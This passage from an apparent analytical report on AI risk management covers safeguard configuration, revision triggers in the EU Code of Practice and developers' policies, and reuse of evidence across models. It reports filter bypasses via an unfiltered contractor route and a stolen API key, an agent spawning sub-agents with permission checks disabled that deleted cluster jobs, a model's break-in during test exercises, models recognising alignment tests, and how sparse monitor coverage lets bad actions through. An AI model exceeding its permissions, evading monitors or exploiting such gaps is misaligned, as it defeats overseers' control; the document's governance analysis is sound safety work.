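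The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic meant for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. The risk model could have treated blocking and later review as two barriers, but this one setting disabled both, which nuclear engineers would call a common-cause failure. Anthropic had also reduced its reliance on a possible third barrier, offline monitoring, which looks for ways around the filters after the fact. In February it reported that it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

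The same report listed who could use Claude without the filters: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. Anthropic said it vetted such cases manually. An earlier Anthropic safeguards report gave a similar assurance and added that the vetting covered an organisation's legitimacy and security practices. The list omitted the contractors, who outnumbered all the listed users outside government by about five to one. Only the outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the individuals and small groups that Anthropic's main biological risk model covers. Anthropic now accepts that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to make the model misbehave.

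A small unfiltered route can let through more dangerous requests than a good filter misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filters miss 1% of the dangerous requests they check, and that 2% of all dangerous requests arrive by a route with no filter. The overall miss rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%, three times the 1% in the risk model. Halving the filters' miss rate would reduce the overall rate to about 2.5%, while closing the route would bring it back to 1%.

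After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose.

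This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about red-teamers, whose job Anthropic described as the most promising for an attacker. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, and one of the 378 concealed a real attempt, the sample had an 8% chance of including it. With five real attempts, the chance of including at least one would be 34%. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job, so even someone who read the right transcript might not recognise the attempt.

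Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning assumes, as its February report did, that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. thezvi objects that an attacker might be stuck on a single problem, which one conversation could solve. Anthropic was not confident about this point in February. A patient attacker could also spread a project over many short conversations, and Anthropic cites this possibility to justify keeping customers' data for 30 days. Short conversations are therefore only modestly reassuring, and the total number of related questions each contractor asked would be a better guide.

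In February Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "very low". In August it revised its rating of the risk at that time to "low". It also now considers it more likely that it has other gaps it doesn't know about.

This was a failure of configuration control. People outside the company had spent months trying to break the filters for rewards. Even if those tests were all accurate, the risk model was wrong because it applied their results to traffic that never went through the filters. In Anthropic's words, the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A log of later changes would not have shown the gap, because it had been there from the start. A better check would be to use network records to list every route to the model, test each route with a request that the filters should block, and confirm that the request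 was both blocked and logged.

In April 2026 an outside tip revealed that a few of the contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. An inventory that listed only authorised users would have been wrong during those two weeks.

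### Open weights and hosted models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the filters around the model and train away its refusals. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. It can no longer list the configurations in use, so it has to estimate the risk from the most dangerous ones that people could plausibly build.

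Developers of closed models already do some testing with safeguards removed. In one trial that Anthropic describes, volunteers had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, below the threshold of 2.8 times. Every participant's plan contained critical errors. For an open-weight model, this kind of test would be close to normal conditions of use, since any user can remove the safeguards. The result would still be a minimum estimate, because someone may later train the model on better data or build a better scaffold for it. The developer might learn of such an improvement only from a published paper or an attack.

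Some of a closed model's capabilities can also end up outside its configuration through distillation. Someone collects the model's outputs and trains another model on them, which may pass on dangerous skills without the filters. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the other model's performance at high-risk tasks. Its defences include rewriting some of the text that Claude produces between actions. To test them, the company fine-tuned base models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. By mid-July, the defences protected only Fable 5.

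A company that uses a model on someone else's servers can't see the model's configuration, though the provider can. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case in traditional engineering can rely on a configuration that stays fixed after approval. The owner of an AI application often can't promise this, because the application depends on a model that its provider may update without notice.

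In June 2026 some users found that Fable 5 was passing certain requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, without telling them when it did so. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but in a 319-page document. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints from researchers and promised to make each switch visible. Opus 4.8 would still answer the flagged requests. The lack of notice was a bigger problem for risk modelling than the switching itself, because an outside tester measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could have been measuring a mixture of two models without knowing it, and would then have underestimated what Fable 5 could do with the safeguard off.

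Customers can look for hidden changes by running the same tests every day. With 200 tests, a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% would usually stand out from chance variation. But if an update introduced a harmful behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests, 200 tests would have only a 2% chance of revealing it. Rare behaviours matter most for serious harm, so customers need the provider to tell them about changes.

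### Shared workspaces and internal models

Agents can change a configuration while they work. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a group of linked computers, with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and monitoring didn't cover those either. Staff found out when one of them deleted many jobs running on the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

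An inventory with one entry per agent would not have helped, because the agents that caused the trouble didn't exist when the task began. A useful inventory would have to record what an agent may create, what permissions it can pass on and what other people's work it can reach. The assessment here should cover the whole workspace. If agents check one another's work, the risk model also has to account for weaknesses they may share. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review changes to its code, a large majority of which Claude writes. Two closely related models may well overlook the same flaw, so it would be optimistic to treat the reviewer as an independent barrier.

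A developer's own use of a model can differ from the public's in almost every part of the inventory. Public users mostly reach a model through a product with filters, while employees may give it access to training code, computing clusters and the systems that monitor it. Testing can differ too. Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use, had not been through the full set of tests that come before a public release, although Anthropic first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. A rating for the public model therefore can't stand in for a rating of the internal model, even where the weights are the same.

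A test result for an internal monitor also has to be read alongside the monitor's coverage. In February Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor had caught 91% of 187 staged attacks by coding agents. For more than nine in ten employees, the supervisor was running on at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. At that minimum rate, it would catch an isolated bad action only about 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.91). The true figure was higher because the supervisor also read earlier steps of each session it examined, but an analyst who entered a 9% chance of a miss in the risk model, based on the test result alone, could still understate the risk.

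### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

A workable rule is that whoever can change a part of the configuration should record the change and tell everyone whose risk model depends on it. The developer would then be responsible for the weights, the filters and all exemptions from the filters, including those for its own staff and suppliers. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four of the hacking tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. Although the partner built the tests, Anthropic was in a position to check the network connection before each one.

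A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a service on the model or uses it in its own work, would record its system prompts, tools and permissions. A bank that lets an agent make payments changes the harm the agent could do, and the bank's AI supplier may never see that change. Lee and colleagues propose that developers and system owners keep versioned safety cases and update them after each round of design or testing. An outside body would check the documents, and a shared registry would store them. Developers and system owners could then look up each other's assumptions, provided both kept their parts up to date.

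Fine-tuning through a developer's own service falls between the two. With a few negotiated exceptions, Anthropic filters customers' training data and runs automated tests of whether the model has become more willing to do harm. Its inventory lists the alignment of most fine-tuned models as not evaluated, so a customer who plans to give such a model broad permissions can't assume that Anthropic has checked how it will behave as an agent. Only the customer knows about the permissions, so the customer should be responsible for testing the model with those permissions.

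Developers sometimes agree not to monitor how their systems are used. In February Anthropic did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its version for US government users with security clearances. Only the agencies could count their use or notice an incident, so a risk model that covers them has to rely on their reports or on cautious assumptions. Anthropic has also had arrangements with commercial customers under which it keeps none of their data. It plans to keep data for 30 days on its most capable models, which would help it detect attacks spread over many requests, including some that use a customer's stolen key against that customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicts that heavily regulated customers will leave as a result. Deployers could report their agent-hours, tools and permission levels without handing over any conversations. A developer could then update its exposure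 figures, but to find misuse it would still need the conversations or a deployer willing to search them.

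## Which changes should trigger a revision

To keep an AI system's risk model current, someone has to decide which changes to the system make its risk estimate wrong, even if every change is logged. Developers can decide some of this in advance by adopting triggers, which are stated conditions that oblige them to revise the risk model, such as the passing of six months or the launch of a much more capable AI model.

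### Seven kinds of trigger

| Kind of trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Six months have passed since the last revision | A sharp change the week after a revision |
| Training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) | A new model took four times as much as the last one assessed | Gains from better tools, prompts or longer thinking |
| Capability jump | A model passes a hacking test that earlier models failed | Skills that nobody tests, and heavier use of old skills |
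| New affordance or access | An agent gets a web browser, or a private product opens to the public | Changes that customers make out of the developer's sight |
| Weakened safeguard | A filter starts to miss more dangerous requests | Gaps that were there from the start |
| Incident | An agent breaks out of its test environment | Failures that haven't happened yet or that nobody noticed |
| Loss of faith in an evaluation | Researchers find that a model can tell a test from real use | Flaws in tests that nobody rechecks |

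An affordance is something that a system's surroundings allow it to do, such as browse the web or spend money.

Outsiders can easily check whether a calendar or compute trigger has been met, but neither follows the risk closely. A system can stay the same for six months, or become much more dangerous in an afternoon when an engineer connects it to a new tool. The other five kinds follow the risk more closely, but somebody has to judge whether a jump is big enough or an incident serious enough to count.

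Triggers for weakened safeguards also require the developer to have stated how well the safeguards should work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals or filters). Without a standard, staff can't tell when a filter has become too weak to support the old risk estimate.

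### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains detailed triggers. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run light evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. They also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the results warrant it, they widen the assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment, they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they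 add safeguards and start again.

A full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the market and whenever Measure 7.6 calls for one. That measure concerns the Model Report, a document for the Commission's AI Office that explains why the developer considers a model's risks acceptable. Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The European Commission gives five examples of such grounds:

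- One of the conditions under which the developer said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or the way that people build it into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
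- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involve the model or a similar one.
- Developments have materially undermined the evaluations' validity outside the test setting, materially improved the best available evaluation methods, or given other reasons to think the assessment materially inaccurate.

The deadline for a revision depends on what triggered it. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for a revision. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days. A developer acting in good faith can delay this by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim version immediately.

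A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with three exceptions. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed.

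The first ground in Measure 7.6 could be the most useful because each developer has to write its own conditions in advance. A developer could commit to updating its report if use passes 80 million agent-hours a year or if its filters miss more than 2% of dangerous test requests. Outsiders who could see the conditions and the data would then have little room to dispute whether an update was due. But a developer could also write that its justification fails "if risks increase significantly", which adds nothing to the general rule.

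The examples listed in Measure 7.6 do not include weakened safeguards. These still fall under the general duty to update, and arguably under the last example, but an employee checking the list for a match could overlook them. The exception for unchanged models has a similar gap. A developer whose filter has got worse, or whose model has twice as many users, could skip the six-month update because the model is the same. Only the general duty would then apply, and it depends on someone noticing the problem.

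The exception for an imminent release may also mean that a company launching a model every few weeks rarely has to make the six-month update, because it will usually be less than a month from its next launch. The new model will need its own report, but the older model may stay on sale without anyone revisiting its report.

Measure 1.3 covers the Framework, a separate document that sets out a company's methods for managing risk across all its models. Signatories must reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its adequacy or their adherence to it. Here the European Commission does mention safeguards that have become less effective, along with serious incidents, near misses and changes in how a company develops models. Every update to a Framework or a Model Report must include a changelog that explains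 what changed and why.

### Anthropic's reports and off-cycle analyses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, relies mainly on the calendar. The company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. No risk report is tied to a release. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

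- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

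Both conditions concern a jump in a model's capabilities or risk. A new tool for an existing model, a fine-tuning service, a wider group of users or a weaker safeguard would not by itself require an off-cycle analysis. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next risk report. This can take months. Anthropic's filters were missing from contractors' traffic until April 2026, and the company corrected its February risk rating in August.

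The 30-day limit for internal models can also allow Anthropic to publish well over 30 days after staff start using a model, because the period starts only when the company determines that the risk is significantly higher. If that took two months, Anthropic could publish about three months after the first use and still meet the deadline.

Anthropic loosened its rules partly because of its experience with earlier, tighter ones. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. The extra days had let staff improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. It also found that the shorter interval had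 led them to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods.

The three days probably made no difference to safety. But they showed that a fixed deadline can lead a company to settle for worse evidence, and that a company may respond by relaxing the deadline instead of hiring more testers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation, so a model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic used calendar time for the other improvements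 because it couldn't measure them precisely.

Anthropic later added a trigger based on a named model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. The company had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. Because it had lost faith in the evaluation, it chose to write the reports instead of relying on a test result that didn't require them.

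Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and issued four more versions by July, one of which changed the rules on off-cycle analyses. Judging whether the company met its commitments therefore requires checking which version applied at the time.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is based on capability thresholds. It bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

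In the summer of 2026, a security incident and a jump in model capability led OpenAI to change its plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited an incident involving Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

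This was a sensible order. OpenAI responded to weak evidence with more testing and temporary precautions, then made a formal rating when the evidence was stronger. If it had waited for proof before acting, training would have continued under the old safeguards.

OpenAI has since proposed an earlier trigger. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A trigger during training can catch a dangerous model before any customer has access to it, which a rule based on public release can't do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also describes safeguards that start well before release: sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment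 once customers have access.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers released models and, for some risks, models in internal use. OpenAI expects to update it as the company's processes and the law change. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

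Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company said it may update its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release shows this is necessary. It did not commit to retesting its safeguards at regular intervals. A developer could comply with such a policy without ever revising anything, because the developer decides what is necessary.

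California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law gives no numerical test for a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a precise definition of substantial modification would be easier to enforce, developers have a reason to write a vague one.

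SB 53 also has a calendar trigger. It requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's risk reports appear to contain broadly the same information (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

### Whether new risks get back into the risk model

A trigger is of little use if the developer has no procedure for revising the risk model. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company has a way to incorporate newly discovered risks into its risk models. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on it.

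Meta had the highest score, 75%, because it allowed for new categories of risk and committed to designing new tests for them. But its process would start only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that made one difficult step much easier wouldn't trigger it, even if that step were the main barrier in the risk model.

The companies did little better on the earlier steps:

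| What the policies should cover | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|
| How often to evaluate models | 7 of 12 |
| How fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar improvements affect capabilities | 7 of 12 |
| How to find new kinds of risk after release | 9 of 12 |
| Changes in the outside world, such as more capable attackers | 10 of 12 |
| How to add new risks to the risk model | 10 of 12 |

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. The assessment is also a year old. Anthropic had the only full score for evaluation frequency, because its policy used both a fixed interval and a compute threshold. By March 2026 it had dropped the compute threshold, so the best example of a written trigger in December 2025 was no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification.

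### How small changes add up

Most of these rules apply only to changes that are material, significant or substantial. A developer can therefore release many modest updates that together greatly increase risk without triggering a revision.

Suppose a company revises its risk model only when a release raises the risk by at least 50% over the previous release. It then issues ten updates that each raise the risk by 15%. Together they multiply the risk by 1.15^10, or about four, but the risk model still contains the original figure because no single update triggered a revision.

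If the company instead compares each release with the last version it analysed, the third update triggers a revision. Two updates raise the risk by 32% (1.15^2 ≈ 1.32), and three raise it by 52% (1.15^3 ≈ 1.52). The company revises the estimate before that release and compares later releases with the newly analysed version.

| What each release is compared with | Releases that trigger a revision | Highest risk relative to the latest estimate |
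|---|---|---|
| The previous release | None | 4.05 times |
| The last version analysed | Third, sixth and ninth | 1.32 times |
| The original version | Every release from the third | 1.32 times |

Comparing with the last version analysed is clearly the best choice here. It keeps the estimate as accurate as the fixed comparison with the original does, but needs three revisions instead of eight. Anthropic's promise about models that exceed Opus 4.5 is also a fixed comparison, which works well for the first few models but then amounts to a report for every frontier release.

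Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared each new model with the last one given a comprehensive assessment. This is the better kind of baseline because it captures small increases that add up over several releases. If effective compute had grown by 15% with each release, the tenth would have crossed the fourfold threshold, though the six-month rule would probably have applied sooner.

Version 3.4 has a weaker baseline. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model's tests and safety. If each card covers these risks, every release raises the baseline for the next one, as in the first row of the table. Readers still get some analysis each time, but Anthropic could conclude in each card that the new model is only slightly riskier than the last.

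Anthropic's regular risk reports limit how much these increases can accumulate. A company that releases a model every five weeks makes two releases in three months and five in six months. If each release raises the risk by 15%, the risk is 32% higher after three months and about twice as high after six (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The choice between a three-month and a six-month interval therefore matters more for a company with frequent releases than for a nuclear plant.

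Signatories to the EU Code have a better baseline for changes to an existing model, because they must check whether the justification in their latest report still holds. Ten small changes could together undermine that justification even if none does alone. But the European Commission doesn't require signatories to add up small changes, so a signatory would need to track their combined effect itself.

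A running total also has to include changes across different parts of the system. In one month, a developer might improve a model's skills enough to raise the risk by 5%, gain enough users to raise it by another 5% and relax a filter enough to add 4%. Three separate teams would each consider their change minor, but together the changes raise the risk by about 15% (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.04 ≈ 1.15). If teams report only the changes they consider important, the risk team would miss this increase.

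To apply a 50% trigger directly, a developer would have to know the new risk before deciding whether to estimate it. In practice it would have to use stand-ins, such as agent-hours, the filters' miss rate or the success rate on a fixed set of dangerous tasks. Small changes in these figures are hard to detect. If a model's success rate rises from 20% to 23%, a developer that runs 200 tests on each version would probably not notice, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about four percentage points. After three such steps the rate is about 30%, and the difference from the original 20% is more than twice what chance would typically produce. Comparing with the last version analysed therefore also makes the change easier to detect, as long as the developer keeps that version and can repeat the same tests on it.

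Even a perfect trigger wouldn't stop the risk from growing. In the example, the company makes three revisions, each showing an increase of about 50%, and the risk still ends up four times as high. Managers who look only at the latest increase might approve every one, so they also need a fixed limit on the total risk. The EU Code partly meets this need by requiring signatories to define in advance what risk they will accept.

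### Three classes of change

Developers need a way to decide how much work each change deserves. The nuclear industry's distinction between maintenance and upgrades is a good starting point, but AI systems change so often that it is useful to add a third class for changes that need no new estimate.

- Record only: every input to the risk model stays within the range that the current estimate covers. Staff log the change and the reason for leaving the estimate alone.
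- Re-estimate: at least one input changes, but the paths to harm stay the same, and analysts can measure the new value by a method that reviewers have already accepted.
- Rebuild and review again: the change adds a path to harm, creates a new way for several barriers to fail together, or undermines the method behind an important input. Analysts rework the affected parts of the risk model, and people outside their team review the result.

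Here is how eight changes might be sorted.

| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers move a misuse filter to new servers without altering it | Record only | The miss rate should stay the same, provided that test requests are still blocked and logged |
| The developer cuts its price by 10%, and use stays within the forecast range | Record only | The estimate already allows for that much use |
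| Engineers swap the misuse filter for a different one | Re-estimate | The miss rate changes, but the existing attack tests can measure it |
| Users can let the model think for twice as long | Re-estimate | The model may succeed at more dangerous tasks |
| A retrained version replaces the model, with the same tools and safeguards | Re-estimate | Every input that depends on the weights needs a new value |
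| Coding agents get a web browser | Rebuild and review again | Hidden instructions on a web page could now take control of an agent |
| The developer opens a fine-tuning service to all customers | Rebuild and review again | Customers could train away the model's refusals |
| Staff learn that the model can recognise their alignment tests | Rebuild and review again | The ratings that rest on those tests lose much of their support |

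A change's class depends on what the risk model already covers. If it includes agents that read untrusted web pages, a second browsing tool might need only a re-estimate. A large price cut would also move up a class. If it doubled agent-hours and nothing else changed, the expected number of serious events per year would double too, and an analyst could make that revision in a few minutes.

A price cut can also raise each attacker's chance of success. At half the price, someone with a fixed budget can make 20 attempts at a task instead of 10. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works rises from 40% to 64%. A capability trigger would not prompt a revision in this case, because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

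Replacing a filter may be a bigger change than it looks. If the new filter and the offline monitor are versions of the same model, they may share weaknesses, and reviewers should check how the risk model accounts for that.

The retrained version is the hardest to classify. It belongs in the middle class only if the old tests still work on it. METR's hardest tasks could no longer set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, so new scores on those tasks would not have been enough to update a risk model that depended on such a limit. Analysts would have had to rebuild the risk model using another kind of evidence.

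AI developers should probably be stricter than nuclear plants about large changes in estimated risk. A plant doesn't need a new review after such a change if its method stays the same, but methods for estimating AI risk are much newer, and a large change may be a sign that the method has stopped working. A developer could ask for an outside review whenever a re-estimate raises the total estimate by more than 50% or moves a verbal rating up a level.

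Under the EU Code, a fine-tuning service would probably count as a material change in a model's affordances or use, so the developer would have to update its report. But the developer must finish the update before launch only if the change is a deliberate one "to a model", and it might argue that a new service or a lower price is not. It would then only have to finish within a reasonable time. Requiring the revision before launch would be safer for deliberate changes that call for a rebuild, because the developer controls the launch date.

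### Broad and narrow triggers

Broad triggers catch more changes but take more staff time. In an invented example, a developer makes 40 changes in six months, and a full rebuild of the risk model takes 60 person-days. Rebuilding after every change would take 2,400 person-days, or about 20 people working full-time. If instead 25 of the changes need only a log entry (a tenth of a day each), 12 need a two-day re-estimate and three need a rebuild, the total is about 207 person-days, which two people could manage. The difference would be large under most plausible assumptions.

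Staff who have to produce too many revisions may also start copying the last one and changing the date. Anthropic's difficulty with three-month evaluations is mild evidence of this pressure, although the company reported less thorough work, not empty paperwork. One of the EU Code's grounds for revision, improved evaluation methods, could have the same effect if a developer took it literally. Researchers improve these methods all the time, and a company that revised its report after every notable paper would have little time left to run evaluations. The European Commission reduces the work by letting signatories reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

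Narrow triggers save time, but they let the company that has the most to lose from a revision decide whether one is needed. Someone has to judge whether a change meets terms such as "significantly more capable", "materially undermined" or "substantially modified", and that person usually works for the developer. Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, welcome Anthropic's risk reports but similarly object that the company still judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

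The consequences of a trigger can distort the decision about whether it has been met. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic says this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. This is a good reason to keep the duty to revise a risk model separate from the duty to pause. If the only immediate consequence of a trigger is a new estimate, staff have less reason to argue that it hasn't been met. They still have some reason, because a higher estimate may lead to a pause later.

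Fixed numerical triggers would leave less to judgement, but they can become outdated too. A fourfold increase in training compute is a poor guide to risk if most of the improvement comes from longer thinking and better scaffolds. Numbers work best for things a developer can count directly and that stay relevant from one model to the next, such as agent-hours, the share of traffic that passes through the filters, and the number of people with unfiltered access. A rule that required a new estimate when unfiltered access grew by half might have led to the discovery of the contractor gap, because someone would have had to count the people with access and might have found the contractors who weren't on the list.

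The best arrangement is probably a broad trigger for a quick check and a narrow one for a rebuild. Every configuration change would go into the log, and an analyst outside the product team would classify it. The EU Code already has part of this structure, because light evaluations can lead to a full assessment, but its changelogs cover only the updates that a signatory decides to make. A regulator would learn more from a list that also included the changes a developer chose not to act on, with the reason for each, because a wrongly dismissed change would otherwise leave no trace outside the company.

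## When evidence from an earlier model still counts

A developer that revises a risk model rarely starts from nothing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, for example, it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5, and it based its misalignment rating on the reasoning in its August risk report, which covered earlier models. Reuse like this saves a lot of work and is often reasonable. But a test result describes the version that someone tested, so applying it to a newer version takes an argument:

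1. Evidence showed that the old version was safe enough.
2. The new version resembles the old one in the respects that matter for the risk.
3. The developer can check those respects.
4. Therefore the evidence about the old version also supports the safety of the new one.

### Where the argument can fail

An earlier model may have been less safe than it looked. In April 2026 Anthropic argued that if any of its earlier models had been steadily pursuing a dangerous goal, warning signs would have appeared after release, and it had seen none. It did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later concluded that the models in such incidents kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, so the break-in is not evidence of a hidden goal. But nobody examined the transcript for seven months, so the lack of observed warning signs is weaker evidence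 of safety than it seems.

It also matters why the old version was safe. A model can be harmless because it behaves well or because it is too weak to do much damage, and the second reason no longer applies once a stronger model replaces it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview. It criticised Anthropic's argument that its assessment would have caught a misaligned model, but did not think the problem was critical yet, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

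How closely a new model resembles an earlier one depends on the risk in question. If retraining improves a model's coding and leaves its biology skills unchanged, the old biology results may still hold while the hacking results are out of date. It is fair to start by assuming that a company's successive models are alike, mainly because the company trains them with similar data and methods. But one mistake can make that assumption wrong, as when a bug taught a Claude model the bad behaviour it was supposed to report. Anthropic acknowledges that deliberately corrupted training data could also make a model behave very differently from its predecessor.

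Some differences between an earlier model and a newer one are easy to check, such as which filters are running and which tools an agent has. Differences in the models' inclinations are much harder to check, because the tests have to be sensitive enough to tell the two versions apart and the models have to behave during testing as they would elsewhere.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

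The European Commission's Code of Practice includes a formal test for whether evidence from an earlier model carries over to a new one. Under Appendix 2 of its safety chapter, a developer may compare the new model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so a model could pass for biological weapons but fail for cyberattacks.

To use a model as the reference, the developer must have put it through a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. Models already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 don't need this. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Commission assumes a developer knows its own models well enough, but another company's model counts only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the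 reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer can ignore minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
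- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.

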